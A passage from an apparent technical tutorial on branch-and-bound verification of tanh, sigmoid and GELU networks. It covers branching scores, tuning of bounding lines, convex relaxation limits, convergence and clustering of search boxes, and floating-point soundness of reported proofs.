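|f(z) − w| / max(1, |w|).

In the example, the relaxed solution has z1 = −2 and w = −1.362, while tanh(−2) = −0.964, so z1 has a score of 0.29. The relaxed value for z2 is on the curve, so z2 has a score of 0. When a variable appears in several violated constraints, SCIP adds up its scores from those constraints.

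This score accounts for where the error occurs but not for how much it affects the objective. A violation of 0.3 at a neuron with coefficient 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.003, yet it outranks a violation of 0.1 at a neuron with coefficient 1. SCIP also has an experimental "dual score", which captures this effect by multiplying the gap by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. It is off by default, partly because the gap it uses dates from when SCIP created the constraint's linear bound and may be out of date.

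SCIP gives the violation score the same weight as a pseudocost score, which uses earlier splits of the same variable to predict the benefit of a new one. After each split, SCIP divides the improvement in each piece's bound by the width of the piece, and keeps separate averages for lower and upper pieces. For a new split, it multiplies each average by the width of the matching piece to predict the improvement there, then multiplies the two predictions together, which favours splits that help on both sides. SCIP treats an average as reliable after two updates.

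Pseudocosts need little computation, but for smooth curves the improvement per unit of width can change quickly. In the earlier search, the first split of z1 improved the bound by 0.116 on [−2, 0] and by 0.519 on [0, 2], or 0.058 and 0.26 per unit of width. At these rates, splitting [−2, 0] at −1 next would improve the bound by 0.058 and 0.26 on the two halves. The actual improvements were 0.142 and 0.104.

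Pseudocosts have little data early in the search, so reliability branching uses strong branching until a variable has enough history, and pseudocosts after that. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) states that pseudocosts typically take much less computation than strong branching but are less accurate.

By default, SCIP splits only the variables in the user's original model, not the auxiliary variables that it introduces for parts of a formula. If the user enters the example as a formula in x, SCIP splits x. SCIP can choose between neurons only if the user declares their pre-activations as separate variables.

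## Tuning the bounding lines or splitting the interval

A verifier can also tighten its lower bound on h without splitting an interval. Many lines soundly bound the same curve, and the verifier can search for those that give the highest lower bound. A relaxation that allows this search is called optimizable. Tuning the lines takes time that the verifier could otherwise spend on more subproblems.

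### Which lines can move

CROWN, the bound-propagation method that α-CROWN extends, already allowed some choice of bounding lines. When tanh or sigmoid bends only one way over the interval, the chord is fixed, but *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) notes that the tangent can touch the curve at any point in the interval. When the inflection point lies well inside the interval, both lines are tangents, and each can move within the range set by the tangency equation.

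Shi and colleagues worked out similar ranges for other functions. For GELU on an interval that contains 0, the lower line can touch the curve anywhere between the tangent points for the two endpoints. On [−3, 3], these points are −0.976 and 0.976. A sine curve can have several troughs in one interval, but the horizontal line at −1 touches all of them, so the tangent point can move from one trough to another without a jump in the line. For a product of two variables, they tune a weighted average of two sound planes, which is also sound for any weights between 0 and 1.

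Every setting is sound, so the verifier can tune the lines by gradient ascent, as it tunes the multipliers for split constraints. After each propagation, it moves every tangent point or slope slightly in the direction that raises the bound.

An early version of this idea, *Fastened CROWN* (2019), certified perturbations up to 38% larger than CROWN did on CIFAR-10 sigmoid networks, with larger gains on deeper networks. On another sigmoid network, it took 45 seconds per image, while a linear-programming solver took 1,860 seconds and certified a smaller perturbation.

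### The best line for one neuron can be wrong for the network

Many verifiers start with the lines that enclose the least area around each curve. In the example network, h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.35, the least-area lower line for tanh(z1) on [−2, 2] is the steepest valid one, with slope 0.5816. It gives the root bound of −0.251, at x = −1.

Moving the tangent point to the left flattens the line. This raises the line at z1 = −2, where the bound is lowest, and lowers it on the right, where the bound can drop somewhat without becoming the new minimum. With a step size of 0.1, the first step of gradient ascent reduces the slope to 0.459 and raises the root bound to −0.110. The second step overshoots, reducing the slope to 0.353, which moves the minimum to x = 1 and lowers the bound to −0.228. Smaller steps avoid this, and the verifier can always keep the best bound it has found.

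The best slope is about 0.408. The two neurons' slopes then cancel, since 2 × 0.408 equals the slope of 0.816 in the upper line for tanh(z2), so the bound is −0.058 for every x. This slope increases the area between the curve and its lower line from 0.80 to 1.41, but it gives a much tighter bound on h.

Kern and colleagues found that the way a program represents the slope also matters. SLiR, their line-shifting method, also accepts slopes that are never worth using. When they tuned slopes without limits on a CIFAR-10 network, the bounds became much worse after the first step. They therefore keep each slope between the smallest and largest useful values, a_min and a_max, by writing it as

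slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ),

where σ is the sigmoid and θ can be any number. For the lower line of tanh on [−2, 2], the useful slopes run from 0.071 to 0.582, and θ = 0.66 gives the best slope of 0.408. On an MNIST network with the LogLog activation, 1 − e^(−e^z), this formula raised the number of images proved robust from 24 to 32, compared with tuning the slopes directly.

### Why tuning cannot finish the proof

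No choice of lines gives the example a positive root bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, at each point, the highest sound lower line touches the convex envelope but can't rise above it. Similarly, the lowest sound upper line touches the concave envelope but can't fall below it.

At x = −0.509, the lower envelope of tanh(z1) is −0.769 and the upper envelope of tanh(z2) is −0.361. Together they allow h to be as low as −0.769 + 0.361 + 0.35 = −0.058. Any sound pair of lines allows a value at least that low, so −0.058 is the best possible root bound. The true value of h at this point is 0.050.

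*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) derives tunable lines for the sigmoid that can reach this limit. To get past it, a verifier that bounds each neuron separately has to change the envelopes by shortening the intervals. In a deep network, tuning can shorten some of them, because better lines in early layers narrow the pre-activation intervals in later ones. Tuning can't shorten the first layer's intervals, which simple arithmetic already gives exactly. Both neurons in the example are in the first layer, so only a split can help.

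### The example with both methods

The table compares the bounds on pieces from the earlier search with the bounds after tuning. As in that search, the verifier updates the interval of z2 after each split of z1.

| Interval of z1 | Untuned bound | Tuned bound | True minimum of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | −0.251 | −0.058 | 0.050 |
| [0, 2] | +0.268 | +0.345 | 0.350 |
| [−2, 0] | −0.135 | −0.032 | 0.050 |
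| [−2, −1] | +0.007 | +0.038 | 0.050 |
| [−1, 0] | −0.031 | +0.049 | 0.051 |

With tuned lines, splits at 0 and −1 complete the proof, so the third split, at −0.5, is unnecessary. On [−1, 0], tuning moves the tangent point for tanh(z1) from −0.534 to −0.936, which again cancels the coefficient of x. The bound is then within 0.002 of the true minimum.

A better split point would have saved more work than tuning did. A single split at −1 proves the specification even with untuned lines, giving bounds of +0.007 on [−2, −1] and +0.031 on [−1, 2]. The midpoint rule does not use this split because it always splits at 0 first.

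Tuning also changes which neuron is worth splitting. Before tuning, all the error at the lowest point of the bound came from z1. After tuning, the lower line for tanh(z1) touches the curve at x = −0.509, and all the error there comes from z2. If the verifier leaves the interval of z2 at [−1, 1], as GenBaB would, splitting z1 can't raise the overall bound above −0.058, however many times it is split. Splitting z2 once, at −0.5, is enough, even if z1 stays at [−2, 2]. A verifier that tunes its lines can therefore split the wrong neuron if it chooses using a score computed with the initial lines.

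### What each method adds on images

Shi and colleagues compared tuning the bounding lines alone with both tuning them and splitting the interval. They used CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255 and the same images as in their tests of split points.

| Network | Proved by tuning alone | Proved by tuning and splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 60 |
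| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 82 |
| All twelve networks | 271 | 558 |

The test left out images that untuned CROWN could verify and images on which an attack succeeded, so these are not success rates on ordinary images. Suppose that, out of 100 images, untuned CROWN verifies 60 and an attack succeeds on 10. If tuning verifies 10 of the remaining 30 and splitting verifies another 10, the success rate on the filtered images doubles from 33% to 67%. On all 100 images, it rises from 70% to 80%.

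Their MNIST experiments had no such filter. Across the eight sigmoid and tanh networks, tuning added 182 proofs to the 371 from untuned CROWN, while splitting added 32. The filter may explain only part of the difference from CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks to resist attacks, and a lack of such training may explain the loose root bounds on some MNIST networks.

Larger perturbations can also leave bounds too loose for splitting to help much. On the GELU 4×100 network, splitting raised the count from 39 to 65 at ε = 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at ε = 8/255. With sigmoid, splitting still raised the count from 16 to 37 at ε = 8/255.

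### SLiR's experiments

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. These experiments used bound propagation without splitting, either with the initial lines or after 20 steps of gradient tuning for each output bound, so the figure is not a comparison with the full α,β-CROWN.

The main test used convolutional networks with six activations and 100 images per network. The table gives the MNIST results, for which ε = 8/255. The fixed-line column shows the best result among SOL, LinSyn and an example-guided method, three earlier tools that don't tune their lines. Cells with two numbers give the counts before and after tuning.

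| Activation | Best fixed-line tool | α-CROWN | SLiR | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 16 | 1, 3 | 18, 25 | 88 |
| GELU | 73 | 64, 70 | 72, 75 | 92 |
| LiSHT | 11 | 0, 9 | 81, 86 | 95 |
| LogLog | 24 | failed | 23, 32 | 85 |
| Mish | 28 | 0, 6 | 63, 66 | 92 |
| Swish | 76 | 34, 47 | 76, 76 | 86 |

The factor of 7.8 matches the LiSHT row, where SLiR proved 86 images and the example-guided method proved 11. LiSHT is z·tanh(z), a much less common activation than GELU. Most of the advantage existed before any tuning, when SLiR proved 81 images. For GELU, SLiR proved only two more images than the best other tool.

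On MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR and α-CROWN each verified 33 images with sigmoid activations. With tanh, SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN verified 20. SLiR took longer in both cases, so its main advantage for common activations is that it needs much less code. For unusual activations, SLiR can give a useful bound where α-CROWN gives almost none. For example, α-CROWN breaks Mish into many elementary operations, which loosens the bounds and slows propagation.

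Tuning helped SLiR less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It raised the total over six networks from 103 to 108 on CIFAR-10, while the MNIST total rose from 333 to 360. Kern and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks had narrower pre-activation intervals, which leave fewer slopes to choose from.

### Bounding several neurons together

The limit on tuning applies to relaxations that treat each neuron separately. A multi-neuron relaxation also limits combinations of outputs. In the example, the single constraint

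tanh(z1) − tanh(z2) ≥ −0.301

would prove the specification without any split. Separate bounds miss it because they ignore that z1 is always twice z2. But finding the strongest constraint of this kind amounts to minimizing h, so practical methods look for weaker constraints on small groups of neurons.

Even small groups require a lot of computation when the activations are smooth. *PRIMA* (2021) reports that an exact convex-hull algorithm can take minutes to find the constraints for one group of three tanh or sigmoid neurons, while PRIMA's approximate method takes about 10 milliseconds. On the eight MNIST networks above, PRIMA verified 444 images in its developers' experiments, and tuned single-neuron lines verified 553 in experiments by Shi and colleagues. Good tuning can therefore be more effective in practice, even though joint constraints can in principle go beyond the single-neuron limit.

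A verifier can also combine joint constraints with splitting, as *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) does for ReLU networks. Shmuel and Katz save time by applying joint constraints to only a few neurons, which they choose with a score adapted from GenBaB's. They bound sums and differences of the neurons' outputs, adjusted for their pre-activations. To tighten each constraint, they split the chosen neurons, compute the constraint for every combination of pieces, and keep the weakest version, which is valid for all of them.

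On 344 queries, mostly about piecewise-linear networks, constraining a few neurons raised the number that Marabou solved from 202 to 301. Constraining nearly all neurons was so slow that the number fell to 94. Constraining nearly all of them did better only on a network with multiplication and softmax operations, where Marabou solved all 36 queries in an average of 6,485 seconds each. With a few neurons constrained, it solved 29 of them in an average of 54 seconds each.

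*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) preserves the relationships between pre-activations. In the example, the separate intervals for z1 and z2 form a rectangle that includes impossible pairs such as (−2, 1), while the true pairs (2x, x) form a line segment. The method keeps shapes like this segment as constraints and tunes linear bounds that need to hold only for points that satisfy them.

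On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Adv, this method verified 39.5% of images without splitting and 49% with it. β-CROWN, which also splits, verified 12.5%. The experiments cover only ReLU networks and perturbations limited by Euclidean distance. The central theorem is also specific to ReLU, so a version for tanh or GELU would need new bounds on the activation.

### Dividing the time

A sensible first step is to propagate once with untuned lines, which is fast and settles the easy instances. In Kern and colleagues' experiments with GELU on MNIST, α-CROWN verified 64 of 100 images this way in 6.7 seconds total. Tuning raised the count to 70 but took 3,488 seconds on four processor cores.

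If the first bound is negative, the verifier should tune the lines at the root until the bound stops improving, then start splitting. Shi and colleagues found that, without splitting, the verifier could not prove more images in the rest of its 300 seconds.

Tuning during the search saves time only if it makes the tree small enough to make up for the extra steps. If 20 tuning steps take about as long as bounding 20 subproblems without tuning, the tree must become more than 20 times smaller. Each level of splits can double the number of subproblems, so tuning would have to save between four and five levels. In the example, it reduces the number of subproblems only from seven to five, which is too little to save time. With fewer steps per subproblem, the tree doesn't have to shrink as much. Chiu and colleagues start each subproblem from the values tuned for its parent, so a few steps are enough,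 and they keep the parameters of the slowest part of the bound fixed at their root values.

Multi-neuron constraints are best tried at the root, on instances where the tuned bound is still negative. Shmuel and Katz found that these constraints slowed Marabou on many easy queries and helped mostly on hard ones. Tighter constraints are probably a better use of time than immediate splitting when the tuned bound is far below zero, but a few splits may finish the proof sooner if it is just below zero.

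## When the search ends, and what it has then proved

The specification holds if h*, the minimum of the margin h over the input region, is positive, and fails otherwise. A verifier that keeps splitting can settle any specification for which h* is not zero, as long as its splits shrink every interval that contributes to the error.

### Why the bounds converge

Suppose every pre-activation interval in a piece of the search has width at most w. The relaxation of that piece allows any combination of an input x and neuron values that respects the intervals and the bounding lines. If the verifier solves the relaxation exactly, its bound is the lowest margin among these combinations. The proof compares each combination with the values the network computes at the same x.

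1. First-layer pre-activations are exact, because they are weighted sums of the inputs. Each bounding line is a chord or a tangent, so it stays within M·w²/2 of the curve, where M is the largest size of the activation's second derivative. The relaxed outputs are therefore off by at most M·w²/2.
2. Each second-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of these outputs. If the absolute weights into any neuron add up to at most S, the relaxed pre-activation is off by at most S·M·w²/2. The activation multiplies this error by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for tanh. The second layer's own lines then add up to M·w²/2.
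3. The same step carries the error through every later layer. At the output, the relaxed margin differs from h(x) by at most K·w², where K depends on the network but not on w.

Since x is an allowed input, h(x) is at least h*. The bound on every piece is therefore at least h* − K·w².

K can be very large. In a tanh network with six layers and S = 10, the last layer's outputs could be off by 0.385 × 111,111 × w², or about 43,000w². To guarantee an error below 0.1, the intervals would have to be about 0.0015 wide. Real errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel and few neurons reach their maximum error at the same time, but the proof can't assume this.

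The argument also works with cruder bounds, but the error shrinks more slowly as the intervals narrow. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encloses each curve between two step functions that are constant on each segment. The error is at most a constant times the segment width, and the constant again depends on products of weights and slopes. Halving the error requires segments half as wide, whereas with chords and tangents it requires intervals about 71% (1/√2) as wide.

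### Positive, negative and zero minima

If h* is positive, every piece has a positive bound once w is below √(h*/K), so no branch of the search continues past that width. Since every branch ends and each split makes only two pieces, there are finitely many pieces, and the search ends with a proof.

If h* is negative, the verifier can never discard the piece that contains the worst input, so it needs another way to stop. It can take the piece with the lowest bound, find the input x where the relaxation reaches that bound, and run the network on x. The lowest bound is at most h*, and the real margin h(x) is at most K·w² above that bound. Once w is below √(|h*|/K), h(x) is therefore negative and x is a counterexample. A gradient search will often find a counterexample much earlier.

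If h* is exactly zero, the specification h(x) > 0 is false, but both tests may never succeed. No sound lower bound can be positive, and only inputs where h is exactly zero refute the specification. The example network, h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.35, becomes such a case if we replace the constant 0.35 with √(√5 − 2)·(√5 − 1)/2, about 0.300283. The minimum is then at x = −artanh(√(√5 − 2)), which has no finite decimal or binary expansion. A program can evaluate h as close to this input as it likes and always get a positive margin, while the lower bound approaches zero from below.

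Changing the specification from h(x) > 0 to h(x) ≥ 0 makes it true in this case but doesn't help the search, because the bound may stay just below zero. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) exclude such borderline cases by assumption when they prove their verifier complete. They consider the assumption mild because a user can always demand a slightly larger margin.

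### Stopping at a tolerance

Global-optimization solvers avoid the zero case by computing two numbers. The lower bound, LB, is the lowest bound among the remaining pieces. The upper bound, UB, is the smallest margin found so far at an actual input. The true minimum h* is always between them, and the solver stops when UB − LB ≤ ε, where ε is a tolerance the user chooses.

An upper bound is easier to find in verification than in a general nonconvex problem. In the general problem, a point gives an upper bound only if it satisfies all the constraints, and finding such a point can be as hard as solving the problem. In verification, when the input region is a box, running the network on any input in the box gives a valid UB, apart from rounding errors. The solver of Schweidtmann and Mitsos improves UB with local optimization.

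A method is ε-complete if, for every instance and every ε > 0, it stops in finite time with LB > 0, with UB ≤ 0, or with UB − LB ≤ ε. By the argument above, an interval width of √(ε/K) is small enough, whatever the value of h*. What the user may conclude depends on how the search ended:

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| LB > 0 | The specification holds, with a margin of at least LB at every input. |
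| UB ≤ 0 | The specification fails, and the input that gave UB is a counterexample. |
| LB ≤ 0 < UB and UB − LB ≤ ε | No input has a margin of −ε or less, and at least one has a margin of ε or less. The specification itself is undecided. |
| Time runs out | Both bounds are valid, but the gap between them is still larger than ε. |

With the constant 0.3004 in the example, h* is about 0.00012. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the solver has evaluated h at x = −0.53, which gives UB ≈ 0.00012. After splitting the problem into nine pieces, it has LB ≈ −0.0004 and may stop. The specification is true, but the user learns only that the smallest margin lies between LB and UB. With a smaller ε, the search would continue and prove the specification.

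An undecided result can still be useful. If a margin of −0.001 would be harmless in the application, the user has all the proof they need. If the requirement is strict, the user learns that the network meets it barely or not at all, and retraining may be a better use of time than further splitting.

### Conditions that the splits must meet

The proof assumes that the search is exhaustive, meaning that the width of every relevant interval goes to zero along every branch that never ends. An implementation can break this or another assumption of the proof in several ways and still be sound.

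**The search can run forever if the verifier never splits some neuron.** In the example, the specification holds by 0.05. But if the verifier splits only z1 and leaves z2 at [−1, 1], the lower bound never rises above −0.058, even with tuned lines, so the search never ends. The verifier must eventually split every neuron with a gap, unless the neuron's interval shrinks for another reason or the neuron has no influence on the margin.

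**Split points can get ever closer to one end of the interval being split.** For example, we can cut [0, 1] at 1/4, then the right-hand piece at 3/8, then the next right-hand piece at 7/16, and so on forever. Every split is valid, but the right-hand piece always contains [1/2, 1], so its width never drops below 1/2. Splitting at midpoints prevents this. SCIP's rule that a cut must be at least 20% of the width away from either end also prevents it, because each piece is then at most 80% as wide as its parent.

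After splitting one neuron's interval, many verifiers save time by not recomputing the intervals of other neurons, so those intervals stay wide. Such a verifier can converge only if it later splits those neurons too or recomputes their intervals from time to time.

**The bound ignores the splits.** The proof requires the tightest bound that the relaxation allows with all split conditions enforced. Bound propagation reaches it only with good enough multipliers. Without a multiplier, the piece z1 ≤ −1 had a bound of −0.718, which is worse than the bound before the split, and narrower pieces would not fix this.

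Boetius and colleagues show how to combine an exhaustive splitting rule with a fast one. Their verifier bounds the probability that a network's output meets a condition by splitting the input box. Always cutting the longest side is easy to prove exhaustive, but BaBSB, a rule that estimates which cut will improve the bounds most, performs better in practice. They use BaBSB at most levels of the tree and cut the longest side at every k-th level. This is enough for their completeness proof, since every side still gets cut again and again.

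### GenBaB's rules under this test

GenBaB's split points meet this condition. The lookup table has a step of 0.01, so a stored point strictly inside its interval is at least 0.01 from both ends. Rounding the actual interval to the nearest one in the table moves each end by at most 0.005, except for ends beyond ±5, which are even further from the stored point than the table's ends are. Each cut taken from the table is therefore at least 0.005 from both ends of the actual interval. An interval of width 4 can be cut this way at most 800 times along one branch, and in practice far fewer, because the stored points are usually near the middle. When no stored point fits, GenBaB splits at the midpoint, which halves the width.

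The rule for choosing a neuron carries no such guarantee. The BBPS score does not give priority to neurons that the verifier has left unsplit for a long time. In most cases the verifier will still switch to other neurons, because repeated splits of one neuron bring less and less improvement while the gaps at the others remain. But the BBPS score can be badly wrong for a neuron, and the rule does not prevent the verifier from splitting the wrong neurons forever.

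GenBaB updates only the interval it has just split, so the interval of every other neuron with a gap stays the same until that neuron is split. The choice of neuron alone therefore determines whether the search is exhaustive. Poorly tuned multipliers can also leave the bound well short of the best one.

The loop ends only when the pool is empty or time runs out. If the attack that Shi and colleagues run beforehand misses a violation, the loop can't report it and will run until the time limit. Evaluating the network at promising inputs during the search would fix this with little extra computation.

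GenBaB therefore tends towards a proof but does not guarantee one. A rule borrowed from Boetius and colleagues would settle the choice of neuron. For example, at every tenth level GenBaB could split the neuron with the widest interval among those that still have a gap. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, such a guarantee would rarely change the result, and the extra splits might make GenBaB miss a few proofs it would otherwise find.

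### How the number of pieces grows

If a verifier has to narrow the intervals of n neurons from width W to width w, cutting each into W/w parts gives (W/w)ⁿ combinations. Halving the error then multiplies the number of combinations by 2^(n/2), which is 2 for two neurons, 32 for ten and about 10¹⁵ for a hundred.

Many of these combinations are empty. If the verifier cuts both intervals in the example into eight equal parts, it gets 64 combinations, but only eight contain more than one input point, because z1 is always twice z2. If the verifier refreshes its intervals, or splits the input box instead, the exponent equals the number of inputs, which helps for a controller with four inputs but is useless for an image with 3,072.

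The search also stops splitting a piece as soon as its bound is positive, so it reaches the smallest width only where the margin is small. Following the proof above with the constant 0.3004, the verifier would cut the whole interval of z1 into 128 pieces of width 1/32. The actual search needs only 14 pieces, most of them much wider. The total therefore depends largely on how many pieces near the minimum need further splitting before they can be discarded.

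### Clustering near the minimum

Branch-and-bound often produces a dense cluster of tiny boxes around the minimum. Du and Kearfott traced this to how fast the bounds improve as the boxes shrink (*The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*, 1994). A bounding method has convergence order β if its error on a box of width w is at most K·w^β, for some constant K. Staircases have order 1, and chords and tangents have order 2.

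The order matters because a smooth function is almost flat around a minimum inside the region. At distance r from the minimum, h has risen by only about λr²/2, where λ is its curvature in the flattest direction. When h* is close to zero, the verifier can discard a box only if this rise exceeds the error K·w^β. The boxes that it cannot discard fill a region of radius

r = √(2K·w^β/λ).

Dividing by w gives the radius measured in boxes, √(2K/λ)·w^(β/2 − 1). With order β = 1, this radius grows without limit as w shrinks, and the number of undecided boxes grows like the radius to the power n, where n is the number of input dimensions. With order 2, w drops out, so each level of splitting leaves about the same number of undecided boxes. With an order above 2, the cluster shrinks to a single box, or a few if the minimum lies on a boundary between boxes.

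Du and Kearfott checked this on (x₁ + 1)² + (x₂ − 1)², using two formulas for the bounds. The table gives the number of boxes left once they had all shrunk to the tolerance.

| Tolerance for box width | Boxes left, order 1 | Boxes left, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 119 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 236 | 12 |
| 0.025 | 467 | 14 |
| 0.0125 | 927 | 12 |
| 0.00625 | 1,057 | 11 |

The pattern was the same for a harder function with two global minima, where counts rose from 105 to 1,140 for order 1 but stayed between 23 and 35 for order 2.

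*Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) reports that, for a tolerance ε on the minimum, the amount of computation is polynomial in 1/ε for order 1 and proportional to log(1/ε) for order 2.

*Convergence rate of McCormick relaxations*, by Bompadre and Mitsos, derives how convergence order carries through sums, products and compositions. It finds that a composite relaxation may converge no faster than the interval bounds underneath it if the relaxation of even one part converges too slowly at some point. Chords and tangents converge fast enough because, by the argument at the start of this section, the factor w² persists through every layer.

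Order 2 does not make the cluster small, because the constant K also counts. Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, bound the number of boxes of the critical width, √(ε/K), that can surround a minimum at the centre of a box:

| Size of K | Boxes around the minimum, n dimensions |
|---|---|
| At most λ/8 | 1 |
| λ/8 to λ/4 | 1 + 2n |
| λ/4 to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2n² |
| Above 9λ/4 | A number that grows exponentially with n |

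With ten inputs, raising K from λ/8 to just under 3λ/8 raises the limit from 1 box to 201. Tighter lines reduce K, so in many dimensions they can save far more work than their effect on a single bound suggests. But if the minimum is at a corner where boxes meet, up to 2ⁿ boxes contain it, however good the relaxation is.

These results assume that the minimum is inside the region, where the slope of h is zero. In robustness problems, the worst input is often on the edge of the region, and h rises steadily from there. If the slope is G, the verifier can discard boxes farther than about K·w²/G from the minimum. This distance shrinks faster than the boxes do, so clustering is milder. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) extends the theory to constrained problems, which include such cases.

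Another remedy is to stop splitting near the minimum. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017), a survey of ways to shrink the search region, describes exclusion regions, which are boxes proved to contain no solution other than the one already found. A solver can remove such a box in one step instead of splitting it into a cluster of small boxes.

### The example as its margin shrinks

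The example shows both rates of growth. The search below follows the rules of the example's first search, splitting z1 at midpoints and leaving the lines untuned. On any piece in the left half, the chord for tanh(z2) is exact at both ends, while the tangent for tanh(z1) lies a constant distance g below its chord. The bound is therefore g less than the smaller of the two end values of h. The last column replaces the lines with each neuron's lowest or highest value on the piece, a method of order 1.

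| Constant in h | Minimum of h | Narrowest piece of z1 | Pieces with lines | Pieces with constant bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.0497 | 1/2 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.31 | 0.0097 | 1/4 | 7 | 37 |
| 0.301 | 0.0007 | 1/8 | 9 | about 140 |
| 0.3004 | 0.0001 | 1/32 | 14 | about 350 |

From the first row to the last, the minimum shrinks by a factor of about 425. The number of pieces grows from 4 to 14 with lines and from 15 to about 350 with constant bounds. With constant bounds, the number of pieces roughly doubles each time the minimum shrinks by a factor of four. With lines, the same change adds only two or three pieces on average, because it requires one more level of splitting and two or three pieces are still undecided at each level.

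The theory of Wechsung and colleagues predicts about this number. Measured in x, the curvature of h at its minimum is 1.66, and K is about 0.30 nearby. This puts K between λ/8 and λ/4, where the theory allows at most three boxes. With the constant 0.3004, the search leaves three undecided pieces of width 1/8, two of width 1/16 and none of width 1/32, so the proof ends there. The last two undecided pieces lie on either side of the cut at z1 = −1.0625, very close to the minimum at −1.0613.

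At 0.300283…, where the minimum is exactly zero, every level leaves two or three undecided pieces, so the search never ends. Just below that value, the proof attempt would also never end, but a single evaluation close to x = −0.5306 refutes the specification.

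## Making sure that a reported proof is sound

The arguments so far assume exact arithmetic and a program without bugs. A real verifier rounds almost every number it computes, and a bounding line that crosses the curve even slightly can turn a negative bound into a positive one. GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, discards a piece as soon as its computed bound exceeds zero, with no margin for error.

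Rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's claims in practice. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a pretrained network that refute a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must account for rounding both in its own computation and in the network's.

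### Tangent points on the wrong side

When bisection searches for the tangent point of a lower line for tanh on [−2, 2], the tangent at the left end of the search range is sound, but the tangent at the right end is unsound because it passes above the curve at z = 2. After four halvings, the right end is −0.75 and its tangent is 0.041 too high at z = 2. After twenty halvings, the right-end tangent is too high by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

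An error that small won't be visible in a plot, and random sample points will probably miss it. It is largest at the endpoint, so that is where to compare the line with the curve. The fix is to use the left end of the range and stop bisecting while the tangent is still clearly below the curve at the endpoint, because rounding can flip the sign of the computed difference closer to the true tangent point.

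A program can also keep the slope and recompute the offset, as Kern and colleagues do in SLiR. An inaccurate tangent point then makes the line slightly looser, but still sound. The offset still contains rounding error, which the program can cover by shifting the line slightly further from the curve.

### Inexact values of exp and tanh

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic requires correctly rounded results for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but not for exp or tanh. Library values of these functions can therefore be wrong in the last digit or two, and two libraries can disagree. If the computed value of tanh(l) is slightly too high, a chord used as a lower bound starts above the curve.

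Rounding can make an increasing function decrease in places. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, z/(1 + |z|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic but does in 32-bit arithmetic. At z = 16,777,216, the sum 1 + z rounds back to z and the result is exactly 1, but at z = 16,777,218 the sum rounds up and the result is about 0.9999999. A verifier that takes [f(l), f(u)] as the range of an increasing function can therefore miss values that the network produces when it runs.

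Comparing the library with a higher-precision calculation at many points, including neighbouring ones, will expose errors of this kind. Interval arithmetic prevents them from affecting the proof. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and after every operation rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up (outward rounding). For exp and tanh, this requires a routine with a proven error limit. If the library comes with such a limit, it is simpler to move each computed value outward by that amount before drawing the lines.

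### Rounding on narrow intervals and in long sums

A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so rounding a value near 1 can change it by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. On an interval of width 0.001, the largest gap between tanh and its chord is only about 10⁻⁷, even where tanh bends most. The rounding error is then comparable to the gap, so the computed lines may no longer enclose the curve.

Long sums can accumulate significant rounding error at any width. If a sum has 3,072 terms whose absolute values add up to 1, the worst-case error is about 0.0002 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 3 × 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Actual errors are usually far smaller because they partly cancel.

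Rounding error doesn't threaten the proof for the original example network, h(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 0.35. The lowest bound in that proof is 0.007, and the few operations used to compute it can only produce a far smaller error. If the constant is 0.3002831 instead of 0.35, the minimum of h is about −6 × 10⁻⁹, so the specification is false. But rounding tanh(2x) to 32 bits near the minimum can change its value by 3 × 10⁻⁸, five times the size of that minimum, so a 32-bit search could get a positive bound on every piece and report a proof.

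Rounding error can produce a false proof when a bound barely exceeds zero, so a verifier should record the lowest bound among the pieces it discards. It can then recompute the close cases in 64-bit arithmetic, or discard a piece only if its bound exceeds a safety threshold. A 64-bit recheck makes a false proof much less likely, but ruling out rounding as a cause requires outward rounding or a threshold based on a proven error limit.

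Rigorous arithmetic slows verification, because many graphics processors are much slower in 64-bit arithmetic and fast matrix routines do not round outward. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developers' descriptions of their tools. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. PyRAT, another verifier, can run on a CPU or a GPU, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only on the CPU.

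### The network that actually runs

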